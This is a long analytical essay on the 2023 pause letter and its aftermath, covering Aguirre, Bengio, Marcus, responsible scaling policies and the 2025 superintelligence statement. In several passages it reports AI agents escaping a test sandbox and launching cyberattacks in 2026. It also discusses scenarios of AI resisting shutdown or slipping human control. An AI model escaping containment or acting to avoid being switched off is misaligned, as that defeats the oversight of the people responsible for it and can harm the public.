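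In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this position "abhorrent". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues against a related claim, that humanity loses another galaxy with every year of delay, on the grounds that extinction could lose it the whole cosmos. That argument works against someone who counts distant future generations, but Bostrom left them out.

Even on Bostrom's terms, a six-month delay would do fairly little harm. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would end death as soon as it arrived, the delay would lead to about 30 million deaths, compared with eight billion in a catastrophe. With r still at 0.1, the pause would be expected to save more lives than it lost if p is above roughly 4%.

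Bostrom also sees a case for pausing. In his abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes at length, he writes that for many settings of his models the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Aguirre wanted to stop before training because he thought nobody could know in advance what a training run would produce. The agent that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 gives Aguirre's earlier stopping point some support, since it did its damage during a test. A pause between training and deployment is safe only if the developer can contain the system during the pause.

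The 2023 request is weakest on r, the share of the risk that a pause would remove. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the six-month moratorium better than none but refused to sign the letter because FLI was "asking for too little". If a six-month pause removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold in the example becomes 100%, and the pause would barely be justified even if catastrophe were certain.

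How much risk a pause removes depends on what people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts this in mathematical form. A month of delay is worth taking when m × A is greater than w, where:

- m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds;
- A is the later danger which that knowledge protects against;
- w is the danger that existing systems pose during the month of waiting.

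At the start of the paper's worked case, m is about 0.086, A about 1.386 and w only 0.00235, so the net benefit of delay is about 0.117 on the paper's hazard scale. With the other figures fixed, delay would still reduce the hazard overall if research were fifty times less productive. But this case assumes a very dangerous technology, since by the paper's formula a hazard of 1.386 alone means a 75% chance of catastrophe. If research achieves nothing during the pause, m is zero and waiting only adds risk.

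In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute had offered a precedent for a productive pause. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 they prohibited some experiments and designed safety rules for others. Those scientists largely agreed on the problem, while the AI companies would have had to write their protocols with their competitors.

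According to a critic's summary in the comments, *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that pausing temporarily and then removing all limits would make a sudden leap in ability more likely and push work to places the pause didn't cover. The critic agreed about the sudden leap but replied that nobody was proposing to remove all limits afterwards. Whether FLI was proposing this depends on how its six-month pause was supposed to end.

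### Who decides when to restart

Aguirre addressed this in autumn 2023, in an exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger complained that pause advocates lacked "any sort of coherent policy position". He preferred responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company promises to stop if its models' abilities outgrow its safeguards. He disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's RSP.

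Aguirre, one of the organisers, replied that FLI had called for the pause because it objected to a race to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety, not because of any particular capability or risk. His explanation nearly repeats the wording of the oversight reading. He also thought that a company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure as before not to stop, and to restart quickly if it does. He therefore thought developers should have to show outside bodies that a larger model is safe before they train it, and that the pause should last until they can.

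Aguirre said that the letter had already asked for this, but his version is stricter than the text. FLI asked for a pause of "at least" six months and for protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It did not write that the pause must last until those protocols worked, and in its FAQ it described the request simply as a pause "for 6 months". "At least" allows Aguirre's interpretation, but a company could have paused for six months, failed to agree on any protocol and claimed to have complied.

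His doubts about voluntary promises have held up better. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), FLI writes that Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in 2026 and abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development. FLI opposes the company, but Aguirre had identified more than two years earlier the pressure that makes such promises hard to keep.

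### Progress and failure after a year

In September 2023 Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British summit process as a way of slowing things down. In the anniversary essay he counted the summit's Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries committed to cooperate on safe AI, as progress. He also welcomed President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government, and the European Union's AI Act. The European Parliament had adopted the Act on 13 March, as Akhil reported in FLI's newsletter.

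Aguirre wrote that the companies, by contrast, had admitted the danger but had "if anything" sped up, invested heavily in larger models and lobbied against regulation. He said the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned" and companies faced almost no liability when people misused their products, for example to make deepfake pornography. He concluded that governments would have to impose safety from outside. President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the three advances Aguirre had listed, in January 2025, less than a year after Aguirre praised it.

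Aguirre presented regulation as good for the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration had made flying safe and convenient, whereas poor training and safety standards had contributed to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which in his view "effectively shuttered" American nuclear energy. He argued that a similar AI disaster would deprive people of the technology's benefits. A sceptic could use the same example to show the harm of too much caution, since the accident caused no known deaths but American companies started almost no new reactor projects for decades afterwards.

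In 2024, Aguirre listed the dangers as misinformation, mass automation, terrorists building biological and chemical weapons, power concentrated in a few hands, "and many more". His list did not include human extinction. He recommended "narrow and controllable" systems for specific problems instead of ever larger general ones.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's next major appeal put the most extreme danger first. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that should not end before two conditions hold:

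- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

Above this demand, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives its aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Tegmark had claimed a similar purpose for the 2023 letter, but only in retrospect.

The number of signatures rose quickly. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, an early report, counted more than 1,500, and the Future of Life Institute's newsletter for the month was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The total on the institute's list of open letters later reached 134,015, more than four times the 31,810 on the pause letter.

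Bengio, Stuart Russell, Harari and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both texts. *FLI open letter*, a 2023 forum post, lists all four as signatories of the pause letter. Hardin's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which is dated later than the launch, lists them again. The new names included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. AI News' *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears* noted that no senior leader of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Musk's company xAI had signed, which means that Musk, who signed the pause letter, had not signed the second text.

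FLI published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. Hardin reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark described the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the other 95% presumably include people with no opinion and people who want only light rules. The 64% is a better measure of support for what the statement demands.

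### A fixed term or a ban with conditions

Signatories of the 2025 statement disagreed about whether it called for a ban. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban", unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings, because a rule against building something until it is safe is a ban for as long as nobody knows how to make it safe.

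In 2023 FLI set its threshold at GPT-4, which already existed. A laboratory could tell, at least roughly, whether it was training something larger, and would have had to stop that day. FLI's later statement concerns superintelligence, which does not exist yet and which FLI has defined in two ways. On the statement's page it is AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in Hardin's announcement the word is "most". A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. It is also unclear when development begins, because a company can describe each new model as an ordinary improvement on the last.

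The 2025 conditions are a better way to end the restriction than a six-month term. A six-month term expires whether or not anyone has learned anything, whereas the 2025 conditions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In the formula, a longer wait raises both r and C. If C is 1 for six months, it might be 20 for ten years. If waiting for scientific agreement removed 90% of the risk, the threshold would be 20 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 2.2%. A ban twenty times as long as the original pause would therefore be justified at only about twice the probability of catastrophe.

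Because the ban has no end date, FLI also can't be accused of another false alarm when a deadline passes, but it loses an occasion to admit a mistake. Even if superintelligence could be built safely, the ban would continue until enough scientists and members of the public believed that, and FLI named no body to decide when enough of them did.

Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate about the statement, attacked this vagueness. He thought that any practical version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would need some form of global coordination, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Ball is right that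 the hard choices are about enforcement. But FLI had given far more detail in 2023, with seven governance measures and a threshold, and critics attacked the threshold.

### From superintelligence to self-improvement

In 2026 FLI directed its demand at a more immediate target, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors. It also found allies well outside AI research. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, include FLI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

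By then some of the companies' own leaders were talking about slowing down. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". Aguirre's 2024 objection applies to that condition, because he thought development should slow before anyone could see an emergency.

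The disagreement reached the United Nations in September. According to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, a new UN science report warned of "a slight but real potential of catastrophic and irreversible harm". The formula favours caution when there is a slight chance of an enormous loss. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any global scheme of control and repeated the false-alarm argument, saying the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted death from global warming within 12 years.

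Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to enforce four measures at once:

- licensing that makes companies guarantee safety both before development and before release;
- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement";
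- exclusion from the market of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Requiring a licence before development would turn the main rule of the 2023 letter into law. Four days later, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement by heads of state with *We must pressure AI companies*. He asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe. He also insisted that governments not shield AI companies from liability.

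Aguirre's reasons had changed by this point. In 2024 he had based his case on uncertainty about what the next models would do. Now he said that companies had "already lost control of their products", which were escaping containment and committing crimes. In November FLI went further and wrote that the pursuit of recursive self-improvement "will rapidly create systems we cannot control" and could kill millions of people. This forecast is much firmer than anything in the pause letter about GPT-4's successor, and critics will be able to hold FLI to it. FLI introduced the forecast with "Experts agree", although Aguirre, quoted on the same page, claimed only "most experts". The page also quotes Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

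Aguirre called on Anthropic to stop its drive for self-improvement immediately and to push for a law binding its competitors. In 2023 FLI had stressed that companies could not easily stop alone, so asking one of them to go first is a real change. It had also said in its FAQ that six months was too short for others to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models such pauses, finds that a competitor six months behind would take about 12 months to overtake a leader that stops alone. That figure largely reflects the model's assumed catch-up time of 12 months. If it is roughly right, Anthropic could halt briefly without being overtaken, but lawmakers would have about a year to bind its rivals.

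## Yoshua Bengio's account of competition, misuse and regulation

FLI consulted Yoshua Bengio on the draft of the pause letter, and he became one of its leading signatories. He is a professor of computer science at the University of Montreal and has worked since the 1980s on neural networks, the learning programs on which today's language models depend. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. False names had appeared on FLI's list of signatories, but Patriquin (2023) reported that Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, confirmed Bengio had knowingly signed.

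Aguirre based his case for a pause on what developers could not know about their next model. Bengio's reasons had more to do with people. He worried about companies that had stopped being careful, governments that moved too slowly, and anyone who might use the new tools to deceive voters. He explained this at FLI's press conference in the week of the letter and in a blog post in April 2023.

### Why he signed

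In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". In a 2023 interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that most researchers had expected systems as competent as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50.

Bengio also believed that GPT-4 had passed the Turing test, meaning that it could converse well enough for a person to mistake it for a human. He called this a "critical threshold" because people could use such a machine to manipulate others for political ends. FLI had not given this reason for setting the limit at GPT-4, and it concerned a model already on sale.

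A pause on training stronger models would still have left GPT-4 available to propagandists. Bengio wanted to address that separately, by having AI-made content carry a stamp or watermark, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio, major tech leaders call for six-month pause* reports from the press conference. The pause was meant to give governments time to prepare before more capable models arrived.

Bengio complained that ChatGPT had changed how AI companies behaved. He wrote that commercial competition had "increased tenfold", and that there was a real risk of companies rushing to build giant systems and abandoning the transparency and open science they had developed over the previous decade. OpenAI, for example, had just withheld GPT-4's size and training methods from its technical report, giving competition as one of the reasons. Bengio thought less cautious companies could now get ahead by cutting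 back on prudence and ethical review. He suspected that many people in the industry were hoping for regulation that would bind their rivals too.

Bengio also feared that powerful AI would concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, threatening democracy, the balance of global security, and markets, which need competition to work. A company could become too powerful even if its model works as intended and is used legally. A six-month pause would have done little to prevent this, because the same few companies would still have owned most of the computing power, even if rivals had caught up with GPT-4. He proposed slower remedies, such as international treaties and public money for AI in neglected fields like health research and climate change.

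All of these remedies needed governments to act, and Bengio's last main reason for signing was that law is slow. He told the press conference, "We can't let the industry regulate itself." He praised a Canadian bill, C-27, for putting principles into the law and leaving the details to regulations that officials could change quickly, "because we can't foresee everything that could happen in the future". He thought Canada might become one of the first countries to legislate on AI. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law, which supports his point that law is slow.

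### His answer to the charge of alarmism

In a list of questions at the end of the April post, Bengio answered the objection that the letter's tone was too alarmist. He said the signatories were not predicting that GPT-4 would act on its own and endanger humanity, and that it would be "technically wrong" to expect such autonomy. But he considered what people could do with such tools, through bad intentions or ignorance of the consequences, "very dangerous –and likely–".

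Bengio was right that the letter doesn't claim GPT-4 would act on its own, and his answer carries some weight because FLI had consulted him before publication. But it rebuts a cruder charge than the reading of the letter as a forecast, which is about the model after GPT-4. He was less reassuring about later models. He wrote that nobody could be absolutely certain that such tools "now or in the future" could not be used in catastrophic ways, and that there was no guarantee against someone building dangerous autonomous systems "in the foreseeable future".

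Bengio did not share all the fears in the letter he had signed, in which FLI asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. He wrote that he disagreed with much of what longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, had written about existential risk. He argued that more distant dangers were less certain and that harm to people alive today was much more tangible. He wanted to weigh every risk by its size and estimated probability.

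Bengio wrote in April 2023 that "the hope is slim" that the letter would persuade the technology giants to slow down, but that it was worth starting a discussion involving the whole of society. He also wanted to put the issue "on more radar screens". In September, Tegmark claimed that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to open up debate. Bengio's remarks don't prove what Tegmark was thinking, but they are useful evidence because they show that someone close to the drafting held a very similar view before the pause had plainly failed.

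Bengio told the press conference, in remarks that Mila published, that society would not find all the solutions in six months, "but we have to start somewhere". He wanted to use the time to make very large systems more robust, work out how to audit them, and begin international talks like those on nuclear weapons. In the April post he compared the pause to efforts against climate change, which are worth making even if they only reduce future damage. The comparison fits a single pause less well than a series of measures that add up, because companies could make up the lost time after a pause unless new rules had come into force.

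### What he predicted, and over what period

Bengio came closest to a forecast in the April post when he wrote about likely misuse. He said who would be responsible (malicious or careless people), what they would use ("these tools and their descendants") and when ("in the coming years"), but he didn't name a particular harm or give a probability. He wrote about what people "could do", so he was calling the opportunity for harm likely, rather than a catastrophe. Still, a reader could reasonably take him to expect serious misuse within about five years.

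In June 2023 he was more specific, telling Mannie (2023) it was "plausible" that malicious actors could use models like GPT-4 in the next American election "to have a massive effect on voters". In August, in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told American government advisers that he estimated direct threats from misuse to the democratic process and national security were one to three years away. That period, August 2024 to August 2026, is over.

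The election warning now looks overdone. Campaigners did use AI in 2024, as Bengio pointed out that autumn, but nobody has shown that it had a massive effect on voters. His warning about national security has held up better. In September 2024 OpenAI raised its rating from low to medium for the risk that a new model, o1, could help people make dangerous weapons. The rating reflects OpenAI's judgement of what o1 could do, not an actual attack, but Bengio had only predicted a threat.

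His forecasts about loss of control had longer horizons. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote in the summer of 2023 that he now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, "with 90% confidence", where he had once thought it decades to centuries away. The range begins in 2028, and he gave at most a 10% chance to human-level AI arriving earlier, so its absence before then would not show that the estimate was wrong. But he also asked what would follow if it took just a few years, and he wrote that more powerful systems could make catastrophes possible "within a few years" through carelessness, malice, or loss of control over highly autonomous systems.

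None of these forecasts was specifically about GPT-4's successor. When David Remnick, host of The New Yorker Radio Hour, mentioned Altman's view that AI was very unlikely to break free of human control, Bengio asked whether Altman meant current or future systems. Remnick said current systems, and Bengio agreed with Altman. But Bengio saw a real risk in later systems, and said that something smarter than people might arrive "in as few as five years, I don't know".

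### From misuse to loss of control

Misuse came first in April 2023, but within two months of signing Bengio had turned his main attention to loss of control. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio set out the argument on 22 May in a series of steps:

1. The human brain is a biological machine, so a machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies had learned and take in information far faster.
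3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues them on its own.
4. Such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals firmly included human well-being, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.
5. Someone could therefore build a dangerous system as soon as researchers discover the principles of superintelligence.

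Bengio stressed that highly dangerous systems of this kind "do not currently exist". The argument concludes only that somebody could build one, and its five steps do not establish when that will happen or how probable it is. The fourth step is open to dispute, since engineers might find a reliable way to give AI safe goals before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bengio accepted that they might, but replied that a slight error in a system's goals would matter more as the system became more powerful than the people it was supposed to serve, and that even a perfect safety method would not protect against someone who chose not to use it.

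Bengio argued that misuse and competition, his earlier concerns, could both lead to rogue AI. The simplest way to get one, he wrote, was for a person with genocidal aims to build it on purpose, the most extreme form of misuse. Competition could lead to one by accident, because companies competing for market share might find that more autonomous systems perform better. He also compared a misaligned AI to a corporation. Society wants corporations to supply useful goods and services, but the instruction it can enforce is to maximise profit within the law, so they look for loopholes and lobby to change the rules.

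Bengio's own account of these months suggests that loss of control was not his main reason for signing. In the summer post, he linked his signature to realising that language models had absorbed a great deal about people and society. He wrote that bad actors could one day exploit this knowledge, with catastrophic results for democracy, public safety and national security. They could turn an apparently harmless model to malicious ends with a few instructions or a little further training, at almost no cost. He described only afterwards how he read more about AI safety and concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

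He also mentioned Auto-GPT, a program that turns a chatbot into an agent that sets its own sub-goals and acts on the internet. Its developer released it on 30 March 2023, a day after the date Mila gives for Bengio's signature, so it probably influenced his later view of the letter rather than his decision to sign.

Bengio then discussed the two dangers together in his public statements. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a Senate subcommittee in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level abilities. He later turned the testimony into an essay that covers misuse by bad actors and both intended and unintended loss of control. That autumn he told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in an interview published in Obsolete as *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he preferred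 the term "loss of control" to "existential risk". People could lose control of an AI system without dying out, much as an escaped animal can do a little damage or a lot, depending on its strength. He hoped that extinction was unlikely. In December, Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, addressed a Senate forum whose title included the words "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

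Bengio continued to call for regulation. The Decoder quotes him as saying that October that regulation can reduce the probability of catastrophes "or, equivalently, push back the time" when something really bad happens. A constant yearly risk illustrates the equivalence. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years, and the chance within ten years is about 18%. Halving the yearly risk to 1% doubles the average wait to 100 years and lowers the ten-year chance to just under 10%. Bengio could therefore value measures that delayed a catastrophe without eliminating the risk. By this reasoning, though, a six-month pause that ends with nothing changed postpones the risk by only six months.

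### How he has described the letter since

Late in 2023 Bengio took charge of an international scientific review of advanced AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. The review summarises evidence for governments and does not recommend policies, so the sources for his later views on the pause are interviews and speeches.

In Live Science's autumn 2024 interview, *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, Bengio explained why he had called for a pause on his life's work. He said it was "difficult to go against your own church", but that anyone thinking rationally had to accept that sufficiently advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. Thinking about his children's future, he said, had made him act. He compared humanity to a driver heading into fog on an unfamiliar mountain road, and said the political response was to "slow down if you're not sure". He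 had invoked the same precautionary principle in April 2023, but his view of the worst outcomes had since changed. He now said the two major risks in the era of superintelligence were that machines might destroy humanity to avoid being switched off, and that people might use AI to impose a worldwide dictatorship.

The clearest change in his account came in a TED talk on 8 April 2025. Bengio (2025), in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, recalled trying ChatGPT in January 2023 while his grandson played nearby. He realised that AI was progressing faster than he had anticipated, and that nobody had a way to make sure it "eventually doesn't turn against us". He went on, "So two months later, I'm a leading signatory" of the letter. In this version, he signed because AI might escape human control. His April 2023 post had focused on disinformation, less cautious companies and the concentration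 of power, but he mentioned none of these when he explained his decision in the talk.

He also told the TED audience that the signatories had asked laboratories to wait six months "before building the next version". That summarizes the request fairly, but it encourages people to think the next version was the danger. "As you can guess, nobody paused," he added. The Public Policy Forum likewise wrote in a 2026 profile that the letter "was ignored".

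Bengio's TED talk gives harmful autonomous systems, the danger he came to fear most, a larger part in his decision to sign than his statements from the time support. He had already mentioned such systems in April 2023, so he did not invent the concern for the talk, and a short talk has to leave things out. His account of the letter's purpose has changed much less. Each time, he described a request to slow down while people learned how to make powerful systems safe, and he did not say in any of these accounts that the next model would cause a disaster.

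### LawZero and the events of 2026

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without hidden goals. That October he warned that building smarter machines with "their own preservation goals" would be "like creating a competitor to humanity" (Fortune, 2025). He signed FLI's statement on superintelligence the same month. FLI, which published the pause letter, is also one of LawZero's funders (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*).

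Bengio told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". This helps explain why he would support a pause he expected to fail, since without a technical solution he could ask only for time to find one. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026) reports another interview from that January, in which he recalled fearing in early 2023 both that people would lose control of AI and that they would use it to create dictatorships or destroy democracies. This account is closer to his April 2023 post than the TED version was.

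LawZero's proposed solution is Scientist AI, a model that estimates how likely statements are to be true instead of imitating what a person would say. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it should infer that they hold a false belief. Such a model would have no goals of its own, and developers could use it to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a planned action will cause harm. In an April 2026 interview, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Bengio said he now thought an extreme concentration of power "probably even more likely" than loss of control, because he could see a way to avoid losing control. His ranking depends on the method working and on companies adopting it, and critics doubt that the method will be ready in time.

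By September Bengio again considered autonomous systems the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described AI agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks that summer. He wanted developers to hold licences, carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system was "safe to train and safe to deploy". These requirements closely resemble Aguirre's licensing proposal.

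Bengio became much more critical of the companies. In 2023 he suspected that many of their staff wanted rules to free them from competitive pressure, and as late as April 2026 he saw the companies as caught in a collective-action problem. At the UN he rejected the claim that they were trapped: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He added that nobody should count on them to slow down, which is why he still wanted binding rules. On 24 November he still described a race in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

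Bengio's standard for acceptable risk has also changed. In April 2023 he wanted to weigh risks by size and probability. In an open letter to AI researchers on 8 October, Bengio (2026) wrote in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, this standard would rule out his own project, because he has claimed that the probability of its AI doing harm of its own accord is a "vanishingly small probability" rather than zero.

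In the same open letter, he doubted that governments would regulate in time, although regulation had been his main hope in 2023. He asked safety-minded employees to leave the leading companies and join efforts like LawZero. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Another reason is that if the most cautious researchers leave, less cautious ones will train the next models. He had raised a similar concern in his April 2023 post, where he complained that the less cautious players were getting ahead.

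## Gary Marcus's reasons for signing despite doubting language models

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, signed the letter while insisting, as he had for years, that people overrated language models, whereas Bengio signed partly because they had improved much faster than he expected. In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus recalls arguing in a March 2022 essay that making models larger would not solve everything, that they would keep making up facts, and that large language models would not lead to AGI.

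Marcus therefore can't have signed because he thought GPT-4's successor would be superintelligent. He might still have expected it to do serious harm in some other way.

### Four posts in March and April 2023

On the day the letter became public, Marcus published a short note in his newsletter saying that he had signed the letter but "had no hand in drafting it". He asked what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and how anyone would know, since OpenAI had not published the details of GPT-4's design or training data. He supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be that people should proceed with caution until they better understood the risks and benefits.

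In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, posted earlier the same day, Marcus quotes a colleague who asked whether the letter would "create unjustified fears of imminent AGI". Others wondered whether Marcus had changed his mind. He replied that he had not and still agreed with LeCun that language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI.

Marcus promoted the letter in a tweet that drew more than five million views and a great deal of hostility. Within days he replied to critics in *The Open Letter Controversy*, complaining that many had attacked the letter's sponsor instead of its contents. FLI had asked only for a brief pause on "one very specific project", he wrote, and for more research of other kinds. Many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones. Marcus did not think language models were close to AGI, but he thought they could "rip apart our social fabric"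 because companies were releasing unreliable systems very quickly, to huge numbers of people, without regulation. He had called this "a perfect storm" in The New York Times, and FLI reprinted the remark in *Policymaking In The Pause*, its policy recommendations.

The longer essay followed in early April and opens with the words "I'm scared." On a scale of one to ten, Marcus put his worry at nine, up from six a year earlier. He attributed the increase less to advances in the technology than to "recent observations about people". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he wanted to make Google "dance". Microsoft had also kept its Bing chatbot running after its notoriously strange conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, although Marcus had felt sure the company would withdraw it. OpenAI, founded with humanitarian aims, now had to earn a return on the billions Microsoft had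 invested.

Marcus then said his "real reason" for signing was that he thought it was time for people to speak up together. He had not thought the moratorium had "any realistic chance of being implemented", but he believed the letter had already partly worked, because politicians in Washington had understood that they could not wait forever.

Marcus's explanation changed a little over these posts. In the earlier ones he defended caution and the pause on their merits, and he did not say until the April essay that he had expected no pause. The two positions are compatible, since people often sign petitions for things they want but do not expect to get. Marcus said this within weeks of the letter, so he did not invent the explanation to excuse the letter's failure. Tegmark said much the same about his own expectations, but in September, after the six months had run out.

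### What he disliked in the letter

Marcus had several objections to the text:

- it was "definitely too hypey" about how soon AGI would arrive;
- it offered no obvious way to make laboratories comply, and China might go ahead anyway;
- its limit depended on a comparison with GPT-4, whose size outsiders did not know.

Marcus wrote that he "held [his] nose" over the hype and the limit. By the time he saw the letter, FLI had finalised the wording and about 30 prominent people had signed. He could have criticised it publicly or promoted his own proposal, but he decided that a coalition mattered more. Bengio's name helped persuade him. The two had argued heatedly in a public debate in 2019, but Marcus thought Bengio was as concerned with present problems as he was. Wozniak's name also helped, because Wozniak had no obvious financial interest. Marcus also liked the idea of signing alongside people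 he often disagreed with, including Musk.

The coalition did not last, and Marcus was especially bitter about a critical statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which he thought "went for blood" when it could have looked for common ground.

The first objection is awkward for FLI because it suggests that critics who read the letter as a forecast were not simply careless. The letter doesn't say that AGI is imminent, but Marcus, who was sympathetic and knew the field well, still thought it exaggerated how close AGI was. He signed despite that tone, so his signature is no evidence that he shared the forecast. The same may be true of other signatories. The thousands of signatures are evidence that many people wanted some kind of halt, but much weaker evidence that they believed any particular claim in the letter.

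### A halt to deployment instead of training

Marcus would have preferred a proposal he co-wrote in February 2023, a month before the letter. In *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, he and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member of the Canadian Parliament, compared three policies. The first was to let companies regulate themselves, and the second was to ban the research outright, as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller had suggested. They recommended the third, in which governments would allow controlled research but pause large-scale deployment until they had a working system for ensuring safety.

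| | Deployment moratorium (February 2023) | Pause letter (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Wide public release of risky new AI | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| What continues | Research under ethical and safety rules | Work on existing systems, and their sale |
| Who acts | Governments | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories are slow |
| When it ends | When regulators can ensure safety | After at least six months |

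Marcus and Rempel Garner modeled their approach on medicine. A drug company tests a new product on a few people, and regulators allow larger trials only when the evidence so far is good enough. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A second trial with 100,000 people would almost certainly reveal it, but would harm about ten of them. Releasing the same chatbot to 100 million people on the first day would harm about 10,000.

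The method works less well for misuse, because criminals do not sign up for trials and a propagandist may wait for an election. Regulators would need to hire people to attack the system during the trial, and those people might not think of every kind of misuse.

A ban on wide release is much easier to enforce than a ban on training. Anyone can see that a company has released a chatbot to the public, but an inspector would need access to data centres to find out what the company was training. A regulator also wouldn't need to know how powerful GPT-4 was, but would still have to decide how many users make a release "large-scale". The essay gives no threshold and mentions only chatbots that reach hundreds of millions of customers. It also leaves unclear whether Microsoft would have had to withdraw Bing, which was already public.

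The deployment moratorium proposed in February would probably have hurt the companies more than the letter's pause. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 throughout the pause, so it could have afforded to wait. Under the moratorium, a company would have kept paying for research without being able to sell the results widely. That would have weakened the commercial race that frightened Marcus, but it would also have given companies a stronger reason to fight the rule.

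The main weakness of halting only deployment is that companies could have kept training ever larger models in private and released them all when the halt ended. Aguirre wanted to stop before training because nobody knows what a training run will produce, and a halt to deployment doesn't address that. The breakout from OpenAI's sandbox, a closed test environment, in the summer of 2026 is an example. Fortune reported that one of the two models involved was a research system the company had not released, so a ban on wide deployment would have left it running.

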